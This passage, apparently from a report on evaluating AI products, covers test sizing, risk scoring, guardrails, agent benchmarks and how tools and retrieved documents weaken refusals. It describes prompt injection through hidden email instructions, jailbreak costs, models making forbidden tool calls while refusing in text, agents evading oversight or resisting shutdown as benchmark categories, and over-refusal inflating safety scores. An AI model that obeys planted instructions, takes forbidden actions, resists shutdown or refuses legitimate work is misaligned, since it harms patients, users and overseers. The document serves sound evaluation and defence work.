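The scores add up to 54, so the disclosure category gets 100 + 1,400 × 15/54, or 489 tests. However, the plan gives one of the smallest numbers of tests to the harm that could kill someone.

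### What a clean result proves

Even if the assistant handles all 230 suicidal messages correctly, its true failure rate could be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, or 1.3% for 230 tests. If the true rate were higher, the assistant would pass all 230 tests less than 5% of the time.

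If the hospital receives 100 suicidal messages a year, a 1.3% failure rate means more than one mishandled message. The 489 disclosure tests would support an upper bound of 0.6%, so the plan gives weaker assurance about suicidal messages, the more severe harm.

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no events doesn't prove a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The hospital should likewise check whether its automated judge recognises a bad reply.

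In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many tests a clean result requires under two standards. The middle column below gives the number needed for a system with the failure rate in the first column to have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The last column gives the number needed for a clean result to be 100 times as likely at half that failure rate as at the full rate. This second standard would suit a decision-maker who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely and considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

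| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for the 5% standard | Tests for the 100-to-1 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Kaur's conclusion still leaves safety benchmarks some use. A few hundred prompts can provide good evidence about a failure that would occur once in a hundred attempts, but little about one that would occur once in ten thousand.

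### Starting from a tolerable failure rate

It is better to size the tests by how often the hospital could tolerate each failure. The hospital can estimate how many times a year the situation will arise, choose how many failures a year it could tolerate, and divide the failures by the situations to get a tolerable failure rate. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | Times a year | Tolerable failures a year | Tolerable rate | Clean tests needed |
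|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient sends a suicidal message | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| An email contains hidden instructions | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| A request could expose another patient's data | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 |
| A patient asks for medical advice | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 600 |
| A patient makes a booking request | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 300 |
| Someone tries to provoke hateful text | 100 | 3 | 3% | 100 |

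Suicidal messages move from fifth place to first because the hospital will tolerate only one failure in ten years. The total is 6,100 tests, about three times the original budget. If the hospital can't run that many, it can accept a weaker assurance and report it honestly. For example, 1,000 tests on suicidal messages with no failures would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or about one failure every three years.

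The hospital could also add a separate filter as a safeguard, sending every message with signs of distress to a nurse. The patient would then depend less on the assistant's reply, but the hospital would need to test the filter. The calendar's approval rule for urgent appointments is ordinary software, so engineers can verify it more directly than they can estimate a language model's behaviour.

Other industries take a similar approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

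A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The hospital can calculate such bounds with the Clopper-Pearson method, which works for any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method often gives a lower bound of zero for rare failures, so it may not show the minimum size of a problem.

Some failures are too rare for this approach. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a small test set. Researchers measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful output, then use the riskiest prompts to forecast what will happen with many more. For misuse, 86% of forecasts from 900 samples to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The hospital could use such a forecast as an early warning, but not as a guarantee.

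Tests that better separate safe systems from unsafe ones can also help. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Such a campaign is nine times as likely to find nothing in a safe system as in an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 responses without a failure to give equally strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. The hospital could check its own tests by removing the crisis instructions from a copy of the assistant and seeing how often testers catch the fault.

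### Why 3,000 prompts may not be 3,000 tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts aren't independent, because the team made them from only 1,600 originals. If a chatbot handles one version of a prompt safely, it will probably handle many other versions of that prompt safely too.

Kaur uses a standard correction to estimate the effective number of tests:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

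Here *m* is the number of versions in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are. With 21 versions per original, GovTech's 33,600 prompts would be equivalent to about 11,200 independent ones if *ρ* were 0.1, and about 3,050 if it were 0.5. GovTech doesn't report *ρ*, so these figures only illustrate how much the effective sample size could shrink.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it wrote 100 suicidal messages and reworded each into 30 versions, it would have 3,000 prompts. With a *ρ* of 0.5, they would be worth about 190 independent tests, fewer than the 230 in its original plan.

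Language models can give different answers to identical messages, so repeating each prompt gives the hospital a more reliable verdict on it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one run of a small Llama model matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised agreement to 95%. But repeats don't show how the assistant handles messages that aren't in the test set.

The test messages also have to resemble real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The prompts within each set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most users aren't attackers, so the prompts may still resemble real attacks. But the difference is a good reason for the hospital to base its tests on anonymised emails from its own patients. A suicidal patient might only hint at the risk, for example by writing,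 "I won't be needing the March appointment."

### The trouble with multiplying scores

Another problem with the original scores was that numbers from 1 to 5 show which likelihood is higher, but not by how much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that multiplication has no defined meaning for such ranks.

Krisper gives an example from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would probably receive the highest frequency rating, but the larger spill would get a worse severity rating and therefore a higher risk score. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

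*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a likelihood scale on which each level is ten times as likely as the one below it. If each level on both of the hospital's scales were ten times the one below, unrequested booking changes (4 and 2) and mishandled suicidal messages (1 and 5) would have the same expected harm. Multiplying the scores instead ranks booking changes higher, at 8 to 5.

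Renumbering the rating levels can also change the test plan, even if the assistant and its patients stay the same. Suppose the hospital keeps its ratings but numbers the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Under the original formula, disclosure of another patient's data would get 653 tests instead of 489, and booking changes would get 238 instead of 307.

Multiplied scores are especially unreliable when common harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. Krisper cites work showing that in such cases the scores can rank risks worse than chance. The harms from many AI products, including the hospital's assistant, probably follow this pattern.

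AI companies use such scores too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises NVIDIA's system, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score each hazard from 1 to 64. The graders couldn't tell how NVIDIA arrived at the individual ratings. *CORTEX* (2025), another scoring system, uses likelihood times impact only as a first step and then adjusts the result. These adjustments may add useful information, but they can't recover the distances between ranks, which the original scale doesn't record.

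Even accurate estimates of expected harm wouldn't determine how many tests to run. The hospital gave suicidal messages a likelihood of 1 because few patients send them. Their rarity is weak evidence of how often the assistant mishandles them, which is what the tests measure. Scores are still useful for starting a discussion about priorities, as long as nobody treats a 12 as exactly one and a half times an 8.

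### Finding failures before measuring them

Evaluators can use tests to find failures to fix or to estimate how often failures remain. A fixed number of tests per category is better suited to estimating failure rates than to finding failures.

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline scenarios to study how to find important failures with few tests. Their method estimates a plausible range for each scenario's failure rate from the scenario's features and the results so far. It then draws a random value from that range and multiplies it by an impact score. The method runs the scenario with the highest result, updates the estimates and repeats. Drawing at random gives scenarios with uncertain failure rates a chance of being tested.

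With 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 25% for an even split. The even split wasted about a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed, while the adaptive method wasted 2.8%. The adaptive method's advantage shrank as the number of trials grew. A much simpler rule, which multiplied impact by the observed failure rate, found 82%.

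These results come from one set of airline tasks and an old model, GPT-4o. The impact scores also have the problem Krisper describes, because a failed irreversible action counts as exactly five failed lookups. Still, the hospital could use a similar method early, when it wants to find as many serious faults as it can.

The hospital shouldn't use those results to calculate a 3/*n* bound for the whole assistant, because the method deliberately concentrates on likely failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few trials isn't "verified safe". After fixing the faults, the hospital should run a new set of tests, because a clean result on the old ones might show only that engineers had fixed the assistant's responses to those particular messages.

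### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm a system will cause, in units such as dollars or injuries per year. Touzet and colleagues describe the model as combining a causal account of the harm with estimates of its probability and size.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

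1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into measurable parts.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose evidence about the AI's abilities, such as benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how those abilities change each part of the scenario.
6. Combine the estimates.

For attacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. Suppose ten fraudsters each send the hospital 50 emails with hidden instructions in a year. The assistant follows 2% of them, an outgoing-mail check misses half of the resulting messages, and each theft costs $20,000. The expected loss is

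10 × 50 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100,000 a year.

These invented figures show what the threat model adds to a score. If a better mail check missed only 5% of the messages, the expected loss would fall to $10,000, and the hospital could compare the saving with the price of the check. The calculation also shows which estimates need more evidence. If the assistant might follow between 0.2% and 5% of the instructions, the original loss could be between $10,000 and $250,000, so that step would be worth testing more.

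Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each part. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range of possible losses. They also compare the result with the risk without AI. The comparison would be useful at the hospital, where receptionists already disclose information by mistake.

The method needs a lot of data and work. It draws on historical rates, incident reports, benchmark results and expert judgement, and one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and doesn't show that the final risk estimates are accurate.

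*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. Each kind of data has weaknesses. Benchmarks are better at showing whether a capability exists than how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident reports often leave the AI's contribution unclear. Expert judgement is expensive and prone to bias, and experts need some data to work from.

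The parts of a risk model may also affect one another. If the hospital's assistant becomes easier to fool, more fraudsters may try. A model with five parts has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten parts has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat the parts as independent, usually without good reason. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work and add that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm.

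Researchers designed these models mainly for catastrophic risks, and a full version would be excessive for most of the hospital's categories. A one-page version could still be worthwhile for the two or three worst harms. The hospital should show a range for every estimate, because a single figure such as $100,000 can look much more certain than it is.

### When to reopen the choice

The hospital's categories and the number of tests for each depend on facts that will change, and different changes call for different revisions. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury assume that teams will test an agent again after every change to its model, instructions or policies. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with incidents and red-team results.

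| Change | Example | What the hospital should revise |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can renew prescriptions | Add a category for wrong renewals, and reconsider the damage that hidden instructions could do |
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | Keep the categories, but repeat the tests because the old results may no longer apply |
| New user group | A children's clinic starts using the assistant | Add custody disputes between parents, and write suicidal messages in the language teenagers use |
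| Incident | Another hospital's assistant sends test results to a patient's ex-partner | Check whether the same route exists, and reconsider how often such attempts occur |

Ordinary use can also show that an estimate was wrong. Suppose the hospital finds 400 suicidal messages a year in its logs, not the 100 it estimated. To keep the limit at one failure in ten years, it would have to reduce the tolerable rate from 0.1% to 0.025%, and the number of tests required without a failure would rise from 3,000 to 12,000. It would then probably make more sense to send all such messages to a nurse.

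A supplier can update a model without altering anything that receptionists see, so the hospital may not notice the change. The contract should require notice before each update and enough time to repeat the tests.

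## What the evidence says about tailoring

Fitting a taxonomy to one product takes experts' time, so a team needs some evidence that the effort finds problems a common checklist would miss. There is good evidence that common checklists leave out risks that matter to particular businesses, but much weaker evidence on whether adding those risks makes a product safer.

### Bloomberg's financial categories

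*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy developed at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. The taxonomy covers investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. The team started from the rules these businesses work under, such as the duty to recommend only suitable investments. Its 14 categories fall roughly into six groups.

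| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Financial conduct | Impartiality (no recommending trades, prices or brokers); misconduct (insider information, collusion, market manipulation, bribery) |
| Information | Confidential disclosures; personal data; defamation; answers built on a false premise |
| Off-limits topics | Irrelevant requests; non-financial advice |
| General harms | Discrimination; offensive language; "social media headline risk", such as violence, weapons and self-harm |
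| Attacks | Prompt injection and jailbreaking |
| For each firm to fill in | Risks specific to a jurisdiction; risks specific to a product |

The question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market) is harmless for most chatbots, but a financial data company that answers it could be giving regulated advice. An answer with a disclaimer would be acceptable under AILuminate, but Gehrmann and colleagues warn that a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules these firms face.

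The data came from four red-teaming events, which tested systems that answer financial questions using news and company filings. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all were trained in the new taxonomy. They produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs unsafe.

The team ran four general-purpose guardrails on this data, first with the guardrails' own categories and then with the financial categories added to their prompts. To measure false alarms, the team also ran the guardrails on 649 ordinary business queries that experts had written.

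| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught: own categories | Unsafe inputs caught: financial categories added | Ordinary queries flagged: own categories | Ordinary queries flagged: financial categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

The guardrails did worse on outputs. None caught more than 12% of the unsafe ones using its own categories, or more than 25% with the financial categories added.

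Missing categories explain part of this. ShieldGemma caught almost none of the requests for financial recommendations until the team added that category, and then it caught 73%. But with their own categories, the guardrails also caught only 23% to 46% of the inputs about violence, weapons and similar subjects, which they were built to catch. A filter can therefore have the right category and still miss inputs because of how people in a particular business raise the subject.

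The comparison also favours the tailored taxonomy because participants used it to look for failures and annotators used it to label them. Some of the misses were not faults in the general filters. For example, 454 of the unsafe inputs were off topic, which general filters are not meant to block. Another 1,687 were injections or jailbreaks, and the team did not test the separate filter that Llama Guard's developer offers for those.

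Most importantly, this was a test of filters, not evaluations. No second group of red-teamers attacked the same systems with a common checklist, so nobody knows how many of the 772 unsafe outputs such a group would have found.

### The cost of false alarms

Counting the ordinary queries ShieldGemma would block makes its 35% look less like progress. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that flags 1% of safe queries in a system where 1 query in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter catches all 100 malicious queries in a million, it also blocks about 10,000 safe ones, or about 100 for each malicious query.

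More generally, if *b* is the share of queries that are unsafe, *r* the share of unsafe queries the filter catches, and *f* the share of safe queries it flags, the number of false alarms per catch is

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*r* × *b*)

With the financial categories added, ShieldGemma caught 35% of unsafe queries and wrongly flagged 32.8% of safe ones. It would raise about 9,400 false alarms for each unsafe query it caught if 1 query in 10,000 were unsafe, and about 93 if 1 in 100 were. Both figures are too high for a business to use it to block queries automatically.

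This problem did not show up in the red-team data. There, 79% of the inputs ShieldGemma flagged were unsafe, but only because more than half of all the inputs were unsafe. The zeros in the table do not rule the problem out either. By the 3/*n* rule, no false alarms in 649 queries is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.5%, which would still mean hundreds of false alarms for each unsafe query caught when unsafe queries are very rare.

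More false alarms are tolerable in testing than in live filtering, because a person can check flagged replies before counting them as failures. A tailored category may therefore be useful for testing well before it is useful for blocking.

### Guardrails that read a written policy

The four guardrails are old, and their developers trained them on fixed categories. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect this training is why adding new categories to the prompt helped so little. Newer guardrails accept a policy in ordinary language, so a business can change the rules without retraining the guardrail. *LPG* (2026) points out that the guardrail must then do the harder task of identifying which clauses of a long policy apply.

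*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do that job. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty and asked models to name every rule the conversation broke. The table compares GPT-5.5, the best model overall, with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guardrail designed to follow a supplied policy. The figures are the share of cases in which the model named exactly the right rules.

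| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 rules in invented terminology | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This test is strict, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only 52% of cases. GPT-5.5 is therefore fairly good at judging simple rules. Models had much more trouble with exceptions. They often applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't. The hospital's rule against medical advice "beyond the clinic's written instructions" contains that kind of exception, so the hospital should test it separately. It should also have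 the guardrail check one rule at a time, if it can spare the extra computation.

Other results are encouraging but harder to interpret. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a fast guardrail with an editable tree of policies and reports 93.72% accuracy on its own 7,033 cases. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms the guardrail would raise when nearly all queries are safe. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails in 8 domains and found that each did better in some domains than others, which is a good reason to test a guardrail on one's own data.

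Newer guardrails can probably apply Bloomberg's categories better than the older ones did. But none of these results comes from Bloomberg's data, and a score for naming every broken rule isn't comparable with a score for catching unsafe inputs.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

Teams can choose from many ready-made tests for agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and recorded the main risk or risks, out of ten, that each one tests.

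| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | A user gets the agent to do something harmful | 4 |
| Prompt injection | Material the agent reads redirects it | 5 |
| Tool misuse | The agent makes a damaging mistake with a tool | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent breaks a constraint to reach its target | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, or spread errors and secrets | 9 |
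| Memory and state | Someone corrupts the agent's memory, or it loses something important | 7 |
| Environment | The agent damages its physical or digital surroundings | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent evades oversight or resists shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 |
| Robustness | Small changes or early errors lead to unsafe actions | 0 |

The counts make coverage look better than it is. The three environment benchmarks are about robots, mostly in simulated homes, so they don't help a hospital evaluate a booking assistant. The benchmarks devoted to memory all concern attacks. None tests whether an agent loses a safety rule, such as the hospital's instruction about urgent appointments, when it summarises a long conversation to save space. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused to do anything would get an excellent score on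 them.

One researcher assigned the benchmarks to risks and used AI models only to flag possible mistakes, so other people might classify some differently. But the gap in robustness is too large to depend on a few borderline cases.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the models would rank in the same order on each. The table shows the unsafe results for four of the models.

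| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentDojo (hidden instructions) | InjecAgent (hidden instructions) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to hit a target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, they used Kendall's *W*. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the ranks for each model are added up. If *m* benchmarks rank *n* models without ties, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total, then

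*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total rank. Unrelated rankings of *m* benchmarks have an expected *W* of 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, because some models will do well on several by luck. Li and colleagues got 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, for the eleven models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would produce a *W* at least that high about 94% of the time, so the result is no evidence of agreement.

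That doesn't prove that the benchmarks disagree. With eleven models, *W* would have had to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), so that threshold corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28, and the test could easily miss weaker agreement. Many of the ranks are also unreliable. GPT-5.4's 4% on AgentHarm is two failures in 50 tasks, and ten of the eleven models tied at zero on InjecAgent.

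The AgentDojo column is a bigger worry. It shows GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 following hidden instructions every time, but neither ever did on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues think the 100% scores are real because results were consistent across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but they would also be consistent if the scale were accidentally reversed. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with the AgentDojo column as printed and about 0.56 with it reversed, which would be evidence that the benchmarks agree.

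Until someone rules out that error, the rankings are weak evidence for tailoring. The coverage table gives a better reason to choose tests by risk.

### The same model with tools

Researchers can measure the effect of a product's design more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) did this with five programs that turn a language model into a scientific research agent. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without each program. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of three replies was harmful.

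GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with 2% of the plain requests on its own, 72% inside a program called DrugAgent, and 2% inside another program, STELLA. The newer GPT-6-Luna got no worse on plain requests in any of the programs. But when the attacker kept rewriting requests based on earlier replies, its rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the program. Under the same attack, however, one program lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 56% to 36%.

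Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the programs caused these changes, and they relied on one model, GPT-5.5, to judge harm.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. Its refusal rate was 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and found that the tool descriptions did most to blur the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The descriptions' structured code format seemed to matter more than their content. Rewriting the same information as plain text restored much of the distinction.

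They turned this into a safeguard that first judges each request using the plain-text descriptions, then runs those it judges safe in the usual format. Across four models, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. Some of the damage from adding tools therefore seems fixable, though they studied the internal mechanism only in small open models.

A model's refusal in chat is also poor evidence that it won't take a harmful action when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) considered only harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When tools were available, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe action, depending on the model. The five models tested were older open ones. The requests were also reworded to name the tools to use, so part of the effect may come from the wording.

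Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, included test requests that stated a goal without naming a tool. In all six frontier models they tested, they found cases where the model refused a request in its text but also made the forbidden tool call. Software that blocked such calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls just as often. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that use tools to examine images.

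These experiments strongly support testing the finished agent and checking its actions, but give less support for writing new categories. A team could take the harmful requests from a common checklist, run them on the agent with its tools connected, and find many of the same failures. The team does need to define for itself which actions are forbidden. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had to write separate rules for changing a student's grade and sending a bank transfer.

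### The same model with documents

Many products let a model search a collection of documents before it answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that this can lead models to give unsafe answers they would not otherwise give, even though nearly all the documents in their study were safe.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and varied which articles the models received. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

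| Model | No articles | Articles containing the answer | Articles on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The main danger was an article that contained the answer. Extra text alone did not make the models less safe. They gave the fewest harmful answers when the articles were unrelated, partly because they said the articles didn't contain the information. This is a weak safeguard, since the same model may answer once someone adds the right document.

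Correct answers aren't always harmful, so three automated judges also rated the replies. By that measure, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without articles and the least safe with articles containing the answer. Even articles on the topic that didn't contain the answer made Qwen less safe than it was with none. An, Zhang and Dredze had found that the order of models from safest to least safe mostly stayed the same, so a test without documents is a reasonable way to shortlist models but a poor way to approve a product.

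A deployer should therefore test with its own documents and repeat the test when they change. The hospital's clinical guidelines might contain details about overdoses that the model would otherwise withhold. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small models, without the filters and instructions that a real product normally has, so their percentages probably overstate the danger in a well-built system.

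### The same answer for different users

An answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. If a companion chatbot suggests skipping breakfast to lose weight, the advice may not harm most adults, but it could seriously harm someone recovering from an eating disorder.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators miss risks that depend on who the user is. They collected answers to common questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A language model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a user profile and once with one.

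Answers judged without a user profile typically scored 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. Judging without a profile therefore badly overestimated safety for highly vulnerable users and slightly underestimated it for some users with low vulnerability.

Users might partly solve the problem by describing their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, mainly because the two lists were so similar.

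The study's main weakness is that nobody checked its judge, a language model, against human experts. The judge might lower its score simply because a profile mentions debt and illness, whether or not the advice is dangerous. The study is therefore better evidence that the user's circumstances change the judge's score than of how many people the advice would hurt. It also suggests a way to tailor evaluations with little extra work. The companion's makers could keep a common set of questions and have people who know the users judge the answers separately for different users, such as a lonely adult and a 15-year-old with an eating disorder.

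### The missing trial

None of these studies applies a tailored list and a common one to the same products and counts later incidents. GovTech's pilot didn't compare the two either. Li and colleagues note that researchers haven't checked agent benchmarks against incidents in real use, so it is unclear how well even the common tests predict harm.

A direct trial of tailoring would randomly assign products to be tested with either a common checklist or a tailored taxonomy. Both groups would get the same budget, so that tailoring wouldn't look better just because it took more hours. Developers would fix what the testers found, and people who didn't know which method was used on each product would count incidents over the following year.

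The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of products tested with a common checklist have a serious incident within a year, and tailoring halves that to 5%. Researchers would need roughly 430 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need companies to report incidents honestly.

A cheaper study could use products that have already had incidents. One team would receive a description of each product as it stood before its incident, with the name removed, and write a tailored taxonomy. A second team would receive the same description and a common checklist. Both would write a fixed number of tests, and independent judges would decide which tests would have exposed the failure. The study would have to leave out well-known incidents because the teams might recognise them. It should also include similar products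 that had no incident and count each team's false alarms, to identify lists that work only by predicting everything.

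## The case for a common checklist, and ways to combine the two

A tailored taxonomy may help evaluators find more of a product's problems, but it makes the product harder to compare with others. It also leaves the choice of risks to people who may prefer not to test for some of them. These are good reasons to keep part of every evaluation the same.

### Comparing systems

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two language models for its appointments assistant. One developer reports a 2% failure rate and the other 4%. If each wrote its own tests, the hospital can't tell which model is safer.

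A common index makes the comparison easier. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one that runs dozens of models through the same five evaluations. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusals count for more, but a model that refuses everything can't get a perfect score.

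The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Disclosing another patient's data is one of the hospital's main worries, so the hospital can use the index to draw up a shortlist but not to make the final choice.

The models also don't all run under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety filters, because that is what a motivated attacker would face. A hospital running an open model would probably add a guardrail, so the index may understate how safe the model would be there. Different common tests may also rank models differently, and the comparison of four agent benchmarks gave no evidence that they agree.

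### A minimum for everyone

A company in a hurry to launch can find a reason why almost any risk category doesn't apply to its product. A fixed minimum, such as the EU Code's four mandatory risks, removes that option.

A minimum standard also matters because attackers can choose the weakest system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could jailbreak either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for under $300, but the safeguards of the other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use, so a company would struggle to argue that it is impractical.

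But companies can still negotiate what goes into the minimum. A standard built from existing defences can't require a defence that nobody has adopted yet, and a list that needs wide agreement will tend to be short. A voluntary minimum can also weaken later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the new conditions for pausing depend on what competitors do. A minimum is therefore much more useful when someone other than the companies can enforce it.

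### Teams without experts

A five-person company probably can't afford a hazard analysis, but it can run a ready-made test. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes a tool in which the user connects an application, picks a test such as "Data Disclosure", chooses the number of prompts, and gets a grade from A to E.

This is much better than no testing, but a grade of A for data disclosure could mislead the hospital. A generic test can't account for two patients sharing a name or the possibility that a patient's ex-partner might write in. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends no public benchmark for data leakage because the risk depends on which data an application can access.

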